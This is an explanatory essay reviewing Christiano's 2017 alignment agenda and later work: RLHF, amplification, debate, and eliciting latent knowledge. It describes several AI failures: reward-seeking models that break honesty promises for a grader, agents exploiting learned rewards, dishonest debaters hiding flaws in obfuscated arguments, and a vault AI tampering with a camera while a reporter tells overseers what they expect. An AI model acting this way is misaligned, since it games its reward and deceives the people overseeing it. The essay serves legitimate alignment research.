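# Paul Christiano's 2017 "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" in hindsight

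## What the 2017 post proposed

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. On 6 February 2017 the researcher Paul Christiano published a blog post, "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", which divided the technical work into three research problems and required any solution to be secure, competitive and scalable. The first problem, reliability and robustness, was to make systems behave acceptably in the worst case, including on inputs unlike the training data. The second, reward learning, was to train a system on an objective learned from human judgments or behaviour rather than written by hand. The third, deliberation and amplification, was to make better decisions than humans can without abandoning what humans want. Christiano described his contribution as collecting existing ideas in one place.

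Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his duties included designing and running tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director while keeping a part-time advisory post in government. That September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company.

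### The assumption behind it

The programme rests on an assumption from Christiano's November 2016 post on what he called "prosaic" AI alignment. He thought people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour broadly, by scaling up existing machine learning, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He thought a superhuman version would most likely come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, or reward.

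Nobody knew how to write a reward that captures human wishes. Christiano gave the example of an automated company trained to maximise its profit. While the system is weak, its shareholders receive the profit and the law constrains the company. A much stronger system could also influence government policy, extort its rivals and become too powerful for its shareholders or the police to control. The shareholders would have no ready way to make it represent their interests instead of maximising profit.

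Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and considered that ample reason to start working on how to align it. He argued that alignment researchers would learn little by waiting, because their proposals were still too far from working code for the missing details of future systems to matter much. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

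Rereading the 2016 post ten years later, Christiano judged it a good description of 2026. The post predates the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. It describes a large neural network that replicates fast human thinking, is coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and is trained by a variant of reinforcement learning. Today's leading systems recognisably work this way. Christiano had put the probability at "more than 10%", which is far from predicting this outcome, but he took the possibility seriously when many people did not.

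He also now thinks the 2016 post put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding of how trained systems behave. He believes the large majority of alignment work should go toward that understanding. The same criticism applies to the 2017 post, which is also mostly about methods.

### Three problems

Ordinary training makes a model perform well on average over its training examples. It does not constrain the model on unfamiliar inputs, and even on familiar ones the model can occasionally behave terribly, because a rare disaster barely changes the average. This is the problem of reliability and robustness, and Christiano listed three approaches to it that he thought could plausibly work. Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training on them. Consensus means training several models and trusting an answer only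 when they agree. Learning the right model means giving the system a structure that matches the process behind the data, which gives some reason to expect it to generalise correctly. Christiano considered this last approach a long shot. He later dropped consensus from the list and added interpretability (examining a network's internal workings) and verification (proving that it has some property). He thought researchers understood the problem well and that it looked really hard. It was also neglected, since most of the field was working on performance.

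Reward learning aims to give a system the right objective. Even a perfectly reliable system will pursue the wrong thing if its training objective is too far from what people want, and what people want is too complicated to write down. Christiano therefore saw learning the objective as the most promising approach. One method is to ask people which behaviours they prefer and train on their answers. Another, inverse reinforcement learning, is to observe what people do and infer what they are trying to achieve, which requires a model of how their actions relate to their aims. Christiano thought these methods were much closer to working than anything available for robustness, though not yet secure, competitive or scalable. Interest in the area was growing quickly, and he was working on a reward learning project himself.

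Both methods treat human judgment as the gold standard, which limits how good the system's judgment can become. Suppose a developer wants a system that lays out cities. Training it on people's ratings of proposed plans will produce plans that sound good to people, which amounts to human-level judgment about urban planning. To get superhuman judgment, the developer needs a signal that is better than a person's opinion. The obvious one is to build the cities and see which of them work, but that would cost billions of dollars. Collecting more ratings does not help, because raters who cannot tell a plan that will work from one that merely sounds as if it will are just as likely to reward either.

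Christiano thought that stopping at human-level AI would waste a great deal of value and would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to hold back. Going further meant solving the third problem, deliberation and amplification. His own candidate solution was iterated amplification, which repeatedly lets an overseer use copies of a model to answer harder questions, then trains the model to match the result. Another candidate was a far more ambitious form of inverse reinforcement learning, which would separate people's real preferences from their mistakes and then pursue those preferences better than people can.

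Christiano would not guess how hard this problem was or how far off a solution might be. Almost nobody was working on it. He named one organisation, the nonprofit Ought, as reasonably likely to make progress, and suggested that in the short term it might be easier to study the problem with groups of people than with AI systems.

### How the pieces fit together

On 19 March 2017 Christiano published a follow-up which argued that solutions to the three problems might be enough to produce "benign" reinforcement learning, that is, agents that do not work against the people they serve. The scheme covers model-free reinforcement learning, where an agent learns directly which actions pay off, without planning inside an explicit model of the world. It runs in a loop:

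1. Begin with a human expert, H. Reward learning turns H's judgments into a reward function, and robust training on that function produces an agent, A. The agent is much faster than H but less capable, since it can do only what H can do and the learning algorithm can also learn.
2. Amplify A. Give H an hour to think about a question, for instance, and let H consult A thousands of times along the way. The combined system, written Hᴬ, is slow and expensive but should make better decisions than A alone.
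3. Use Hᴬ as the overseer for a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A and is more capable.
4. Amplify A⁺ and continue.

Each part is needed. Without reward learning, there is no way to pass the overseer's judgment on to a fast agent. Without robustness, A might be benign during training but harmful on the unfamiliar questions it meets in the next round, when it helps supervise its successor. Every trained agent is weaker than its overseer, so without amplification each agent in the chain would be worse than the last.

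The argument for safety is an induction. If the overseer is benign, and reward learning and robustness work, then the agent it trains is benign. If amplification also works, the amplified system is benign too and can oversee the next round. But Christiano noted that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of failure could grow exponentially from round to round, so amplification might have to reduce errors as well as add capability.

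A second argument, about capability, is that the loop can get as far as the learning algorithm allows. Suppose the agents' improvement levelled off at some ceiling below that limit. Christiano required that amplification be able to cross every level short of the maximum, so some agent below the ceiling must have an amplified version above it. He also required that a better agent never give a worse amplified system. Once the sequence reaches or passes that agent, its next overseer is therefore above the ceiling. Training then produces an agent above the ceiling too, since the learning algorithm can reach that far, which contradicts the assumption that improvement levelled off there. Christiano had formalised neither argument, and he admitted that his notion of "capability" was leaky, because two agents may be good at different things.

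*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which another writer compiled and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains that copying mostly serves to get a new agent started. People often misread the loop as pure imitation, with each agent copying a slower and smarter version of the last. The safety is supposed to come from oversight. The amplified system occasionally audits the new agent in depth, questions it about its reasons and penalises it heavily for anything subversive. These audits are practical because they are rare, and credible only if the auditor is stronger than the agent. They also require the agent to explain its thinking in terms the auditor can follow, and nobody knew how to guarantee that. Christiano later returned to this difficulty in his work on eliciting latent knowledge.

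The post proposed a practical simplification in which one agent is trained continuously and helps define its own reward. This would take fewer resources and be closer to normal practice. But the agent could manipulate the reward in a way that rewards further manipulation. Preventing this requires sometimes leaving the agent out of the oversight or consulting an older copy of it.

Christiano gave the basic strategy a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", of eventually producing benign agents that match the state of the art in model-free reinforcement learning. His largest technical doubt was whether anyone could achieve enough robustness. The strategy did not cover systems that plan extensively with a model of the world, and he expected them to be an obstacle.

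### Secure, competitive, scalable

Christiano thought most research programmes were very unlikely to meet his three requirements, so his lists of approaches were short. He asked readers to argue with the strong versions of the requirements instead of quietly accepting milder ones.

A *secure* solution works even when the environment behaves like an adversary. People often learn that software works well enough by trying it, but their confidence tends to collapse when somebody looks for flaws. Christiano therefore wanted alignment methods supported by an argument for why they work as well as by experiments. He did not expect AI systems to perform well in the worst case, but he wanted them never to respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process.

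A *competitive* solution requires few resources beyond those needed for the best AI that anyone could build by any means. It needs no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation, and it does not forbid useful techniques. Christiano's precise criterion was that this overhead should be "sublinear", so that alignment's share of the total resources falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. If a system takes n units of resources to build and alignment adds the square root of n, the overhead is 10% at n = 100 and 1% at n = 10,000. An overhead that stayed at 10% for systems of every size would not meet the criterion.

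The March follow-up divides this overhead into two parts: the slowdown from robust training and reward learning, and the compute used by the overseer, which is the frequency of calls multiplied by the compute per call. Christiano said he would be happy with a 10% slowdown and an overseer that uses a thousand times as much compute as the agent but is consulted only once in every ten thousand runs, which adds another 10%, for a total of 20%. Training a long chain of separate agents could push the overhead far above that, but if each agent takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier ones together add only 25% to the training time of the last.

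Christiano insisted on competitiveness for two reasons. First, researchers can fairly easily see that a method is uncompetitive, for instance because it bans some technique, but it is very hard to predict how much the ban will eventually reduce performance. A researcher who accepts "slightly uncompetitive" is therefore probably making an optimistic guess. The second reason is political. If safe AI is less efficient, the most powerful systems will by default belong to whoever accepts the most risk. Regulation could prevent this within one country, with difficulty, but a country that slows its own industry may lose to a less careful rival. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of two countries in an AI arms race, neither willing to limit its systems. If the aligned version is just as powerful, both can use it and remain in control. Ideally, they then negotiate a treaty. Otherwise they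 fight and one wins, which the FAQ still counts as better than extinction.

A *scalable* solution keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Data, computers and algorithms were all improving, and many alignment methods fail at some point as learning improves. An agent trained on a rough approximation of what people want may behave well while it is weak, then exploit the approximation's errors once it is capable enough to find them. Unless the reward improves in parallel, success with a current agent is poor evidence that the method will work with more capable ones. Christiano thought this probably ruled out every approach based on hand-written rewards.

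### An objection from 2019

When the AI Alignment Forum republished the post in January 2019, one commenter welcomed all three research directions but doubted the requirements. The commenter first said that robustness looked especially hard. Even if researchers solved all the problems they were then working on in adversarial training, interpretability and verification, it was unclear to the commenter how this would make an agent trained by iterated amplification robust.

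The commenter's larger complaint was about Christiano's method, which was to aim for something known to be sufficient and relax the requirements only on finding a fundamental obstacle. The commenter worried that the requirements might be impossible to meet without anyone being able to show it. Researchers could then spend years trying to build provably robust systems without succeeding or learning why they had failed. If the AI systems people actually trained turned out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, most of that work would have been useless. The commenter traced this worry to a general pessimism about conceptual research, but was less sure of it when it was put that way, because conceptual thinking has occasionally mattered a great deal.

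The post already defended demanding standards. Christiano wrote that if the requirements are infeasible, a clear understanding of why would be a key product of alignment research. It would show where to focus less ambitious work and help people prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. His 2016 post had similarly argued that strong evidence that prosaic AI cannot be aligned would show that the world must rely on coordination, and might persuade AI researchers to take that seriously.

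This is a good reason to want an impossibility result, but it does not show that researchers are likely to find one, and Christiano's own earlier reasoning supports the commenter. In 2016 he warned against confident claims that alignment is infeasible, because such a claim has to rule out every possible solution. If that is so, researchers who fail will usually not know whether the goal was impossible or they had missed something.

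Christiano and the commenter agreed more about the facts than their exchange suggests. Near the end of the 2017 post, Christiano called it plausible that existing concepts would be enough to produce acceptable systems, which is almost the commenter's scenario. He still wanted the conceptual work because he did not think anyone could analyse those systems convincingly without it.

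## How reward learning and amplification fared

Reward learning was the first of the post's three problems to produce results. In June 2017, four months after the post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents without any written reward, using only people's opinions about which of two behaviours looked better.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

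The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and the system cuts its behaviour into video clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or skips the pair.
2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment of behaviour a number, and the numbers in a clip add up to a total.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as it can. Clips of its new behaviour then go back to the person.

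If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the reward model's prediction is:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If A and B have equal total rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 95% if A is three points ahead. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random.

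On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games and fell short on others. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which nobody had a good way to write a reward for, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

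OpenAI then applied the method to language, with people comparing pieces of text instead of video clips. It trained models to write summaries this way in 2020, and in early 2022 it used a similar method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. It also used the method to train ChatGPT, which came out that November. Other developers followed, and reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard stage in training chatbots.

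### Does it meet the three requirements?

Reward learning has done best on competitiveness. The 2017 team estimated that a day of computing for one Atari agent cost about $25, and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. That is a large percentage overhead, but the computing used to train leading models has since grown enormously. Developers also had a commercial reason to pay for the comparisons, because people preferred the resulting products.

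Whether reward learning scales is more doubtful. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the agent learned to exploit what the reward model had missed. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training helped, but this works only while people can recognise better behaviour.

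The evidence on security is worse. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that does the task as its developers intended, but it can also produce a "reward-seeker", which works out what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward, and does that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used training rather than prompting because a capable model might disbelieve claims in its prompt or realise that it was being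 tested.

They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Grader preferences also gained influence during training across 14 coding evaluations about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The balance of influence among other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

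These checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The honesty documents described an automated grader of task success, not a reward model learned from human preferences.

But a learned reward model is also a grader, and more accurate human labels would not by themselves solve the problem. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward, and acts accordingly, gets full reward, so training does not correct it. In the 2017 post's terms, reward learning can succeed and still leave the robustness problem open.

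### How amplification works

Reward learning cannot take a model beyond the judgment of its human raters, and amplification is the proposed way past that limit. One round has four steps:

1. *Decompose.* A person with a hard question breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. *Delegate.* Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. *Combine.* The person uses these answers to answer the original question.
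4. *Distil.* Training teaches the model to produce the combined answer directly.

The improved model then serves as the assistant in the next round.

Suppose every question splits into ten subquestions, three levels deep. Working through the whole tree means answering 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 questions. Distillation makes this practical. In each round, the person consults the model only ten times per question, because the model has already learned to answer the subquestions without working through the levels below them. After three rounds, a single call to the model approximates the whole tree. A fourth level would make the tree ten times larger but add only one more round of training.

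Errors can grow just as quickly. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, and any mistake ruins the result. A tree with one level then gives the right answer 90% of the time, with two levels 33% of the time, and with three levels about once in 70,000 attempts. This is close to a worst case, because many questions tolerate a few mistakes, and a person can ask the same thing in several ways and compare the answers. But the way errors compound explains why Christiano thought amplification might have to reduce errors as well as add capability.

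### From toy problems to whole books

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. One was to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the system splits the problem into two successive questions, first where the item is after 16 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 16. The others were evaluating chains of variable definitions, adding up the values of a function that match a pattern, finding the shortest route through a network, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

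The model learned all five puzzles, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, depending on the puzzle, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. Each question required about twice as much computation as in direct training. This constant overhead fails Christiano's strict test of competitiveness, which requires the overhead to shrink towards nothing. However, direct training is impossible for the problems amplification is meant for, because nobody has the correct answers.

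Errors did accumulate, because the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and that system was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down. On these puzzles, the losses in accuracy were small enough for learning to continue.

The experiment used a hand-written program instead of a human to decompose every task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results therefore do not show whether people can break up real tasks. The model also learned only by imitation, without the audits that were supposed to make amplification safe.

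Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), an OpenAI team that Christiano helped to manage, returned to using human feedback and combined amplification with reward learning. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they used a version of GPT-3 that could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than a novel. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised batches of those summaries, and continued until it had a single summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level, and the team trained the model on both.

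People could supervise this work without reading the books. Having them read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. The summaries were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of human ones. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. For example, the model's best summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* begins with the 2008 election victory and skips the childhood, marriage and early career that the best human summary covers.

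Some of this loss probably comes from the method. Whoever writes the final summary sees only other summaries, and cannot restore a detail that a lower level left out because it seemed minor. Book summarisation is also unusually easy to decompose, since cutting a text into pieces takes no judgment. It therefore did not test the harder skill of deciding which subquestions to ask.

### Ought's experiments with people

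Ought, the nonprofit Christiano had singled out in the 2017 post, studied that skill directly. It researched "factored cognition", or whether a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem. It first had people break up whole tasks, then in 2019 switched to the easier job of breaking up the evaluation of an expert's work.

Ought (2020) reported an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step of the argument and assessed whether it held. The whole argument failed if any step looked weak.

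Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and accuracy was 59% under another reasonable rule. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought could not tell from the data whether two levels were better than one.

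Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from details scattered across the review, such as a character having finished college, but no short quotation could show this.

Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought presented it as a continuation of factored cognition, because Elicit supervises the steps of reasoning, not only the outcome. Ought also argued that building products was one of the best ways to have an impact on AI safety. The cost of human labour probably influenced the decision too. Each two-level argument about a single film review had taken about 32 human judgments, and Ought wanted to evaluate five-level arguments about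 entire collections of books. Language models could do this work far more cheaply. But the human experiments had not established that decomposition works on hard questions, so they did not deliver the progress Christiano had hoped for.

### Obfuscated arguments

Work on debate revealed a more fundamental difficulty. Christiano helped propose debate, a close relative of amplification, in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each breaks its case into smaller claims and the opponent attacks the weakest, until the dispute comes down to a claim the judge can check. The judge follows only one path through the argument and relies on the opponent to find the flaw.

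In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this reliance can fail. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. The honest debater would have to factor the number to say which one, and that could take longer than anyone can wait.

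The researchers did not think this case would fool a judge, but they also described a general method for a dishonest debater. The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater has plenty of plausible but false claims to build on, but does not know which ones are false.

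Honest arguments can look much the same, since they too can be long and a mistake in any of many steps could make them fail. Random checks do not help much. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss it 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to withstand several errors, and that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. They thought this limitation applied to amplification as well as debate. An expert may also know something from experience that no step-by-step argument captures. Christiano later worked on this problem in his research on eliciting latent knowledge.

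### Prover-estimator debate

The main reply came five years later. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

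This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover scores almost nothing because it cannot point to a clearly wrong estimate. An honest prover facing a dishonest estimator does better, because the estimates must eventually contradict either each other or the human judge. Later rounds are worth more points, so catching the contradiction outweighs any earlier losses.

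The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in its own argument and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10. Without stability, an estimator could deny a true conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim.

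An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project as co-authors, found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. A trained estimator might need far less computing power than the bound allows, but the proof is useful only when each step has just a few subclaims.

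The protocol also cannot establish some true conclusions. If the only honest argument for a conclusion is unstable, an honest prover loses, just as a dishonest one would. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledged that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the new protocol did not solve the original examples and should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The 2020 challenge was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both does not do that. Irving agreed with her assessment.

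In *When Debate Fails* (June 2026), Guan and Hou reported what they called the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate reading-comprehension questions, with stronger AI models in place of the human judge. The models barely learned. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

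Guan and Hou argued that the failure came from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, and not just from scale. Their experiment cannot really support that conclusion. The prover was updated only once every five rounds, so it received about 20 updates in a 100-round run, and the models were too weak to produce coherent arguments. Guan and Hou also said that the result does not refute the theory.

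Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got more encouraging results in 2026 from a simpler form of debate between a proposer and a critic. It generated many answers to each question and selected those that a weaker judge scored highest, without training the models. On ten programming questions, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the answers less accurate, but adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain, even though competition between two improving opponents is central to the case for training with debate. All the questions had answers a computer could check, and neither group tested arguments designed to hide a flaw.

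## The turn to eliciting latent knowledge

By 2021 Christiano no longer expected amplification to be enough. That year he said his theoretical work had led first to iterated amplification, then to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification", and then to a new project. Obfuscated arguments were one such limit. The limit that changed his direction was that a model can learn things that no team of people and assistants would reach by breaking a question into parts, even if every assistant were honest and every argument sound.

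### Knowledge that decomposition misses

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) explained how this could happen. A developer trains a model on a large amount of video, and training searches through a huge number of possible accounts of the physical world for one that predicts well. The search takes far more computation than the finished model can do when it answers a question, and it produces too many intermediate results to store in the model. So there may be no series of subquestions that would lead an assistant to the same knowledge.

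Christiano compared this to human intuition. Someone who senses that a colleague dislikes them may be unable to justify the feeling, except by saying that such feelings have usually been right.

People can check only some of what such a model has learned. If it predicts what Alice will say next, they can wait and hear what she says. But they cannot check what it has inferred about her thoughts, even if it uses those inferences to predict her words.

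Christiano thought developers who refused to use anything they could not check would be at a serious disadvantage. He imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the tests would measure neither maintainability nor goodwill. A safe AI with the same handicap would fail the 2017 post's requirement of competitiveness.

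Judging the model by results does not fully solve the problem either. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano used the example of an AI that writes emails. A person may not know which of two drafts will work better, but can judge more easily after seeing the reply, and even more easily after seeing how the friendship has gone three years later. But the longer the person waits, the more opportunity the AI has to manipulate the evidence they use to judge it.

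In 2021 Christiano still thought it was worth looking for an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work for aligning powerful systems, and he put the chance of finding one at about 50-50. He thought most people around him considered success unlikely but were happy for him to try. *My research methodology* gives a similar range, 25–50%. He gave these odds partly because he thought theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there is none. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

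### The guarded diamond

In December 2021, ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the new problem of how to train a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. The problem is usually called ELK.

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and a great many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for a person to operate. An AI operates them in three steps:

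1. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, trained on human ratings, scores how good the predicted video looks.
3. A search tries many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one with the best score.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond in place. The predicted video would look perfect, so the sequence would score as well as one that really protects the diamond.

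The owner could install more cameras, which ARC thought sensible. But a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them, and the owner would be in a permanent arms race with a system that was supposed to help.

The predictor correctly predicts that the video will still show a diamond after a thief tampers with the camera, so it must somehow represent the tampering. ARC's alternative was therefore to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People cannot supply correct answers for the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

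This training could produce either of two reporters. ARC illustrated them by imagining that the predictor and the human each have a network of variables describing the world. The human's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the human's terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

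| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it behind a fake image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In every training case the viewer's belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher. For example, if 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong because the labellers were fooled, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990.

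### A game of builder and breaker

ARC worked on the problem through a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that the situation makes no sense or propose something new.

In the breaker's counterexample, the question must be about something concrete, the answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must know that it is wrong. A good sign that the model knows is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event did not happen. ARC had no formal definition of knowledge, but it did not need one as long as every proposal failed on cases this clear.

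The 2017 post asked for an argument that a method would work, as well as experiments. The game makes this demand strict, because a single coherent counterexample rules out a method, however unlikely the situation. ARC did not think real networks reason with tidy webs of variables. But a predictor could work that way, at least in part, and Christiano and colleagues saw no reason why an honest reporter would then be impossible.

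They insisted on the worst case because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. Working on paper also let them examine many proposals in the time it would take to implement one.

The drawback of this approach is that a counterexample does not show that a method would fail in practice. ARC itself thought it plausible that training on easy questions would work, because translating the predictor's latent knowledge may be the most natural way to answer.

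If every algorithm in the game failed, Christiano hoped to combine the failures into a simple case where misalignment looks inevitable. Researchers would then have learned something from failing, which the commenter in 2019 had doubted.

### Better-informed overseers

The most direct way to defeat the human simulator is to train on cases that would fool the person being simulated. ARC first considered having someone operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the results. The operator knows which trick was used, so a reporter that copies a naive viewer would get some answers wrong. But a reporter could simulate a very careful viewer who checks for every trick a human might think of. It would answer every training question correctly and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

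The next step was to teach the humans more physics, which brought amplification back into the discussion. ARC made the generous assumption that amplification or debate works, so that people have honest AI assistants that can do science quickly and explain what they find. These people can set up and label much harder cases, which expose a reporter that simulates an unassisted person.

The breaker replied that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computing power to train. ARC wanted a method that used only slightly more computing power than ordinary training, so the assistants might reach that limit before they understood everything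 the predictor does. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed humans possible within the limit. It would answer every training question correctly but still miss tampering that exploits something those humans never learned.

ARC left amplification largely because of this argument, which shows that amplification could work as intended and still leave people unable to see what their AI knows. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much easier it is to train a predictor than to understand the same facts, and ARC had no measurement of that. The argument does not show that amplification is unsafe or that it cannot improve on human judgment.

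### Penalising the wrong reporter

ARC's other approach was to keep the same training questions and penalise some feature of the human simulator's computation. Complexity is an obvious candidate, because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a way to look up each concept.

This works only while the predictor is small. The simulator's complexity depends on the human and stays the same as AI improves, but the translator may grow with the predictor. Suppose a simulator takes a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a translator takes one for every thousand in the predictor. With a predictor of 100 million parameters, the translator needs only 100,000, so it is simpler than the simulator. With a predictor of 100 billion, it needs 100 million, so the simulator is simpler. The penalty would then push training towards the wrong reporter,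 which is the kind of failure the 2017 post's scalability requirement was meant to exclude.

ARC considered a subtler penalty, based on how much of the predictor's computation a reporter needs. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and hours later the screen tears. A translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A simulator needs more of the computation, because it can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the viewer will ever see a clue.

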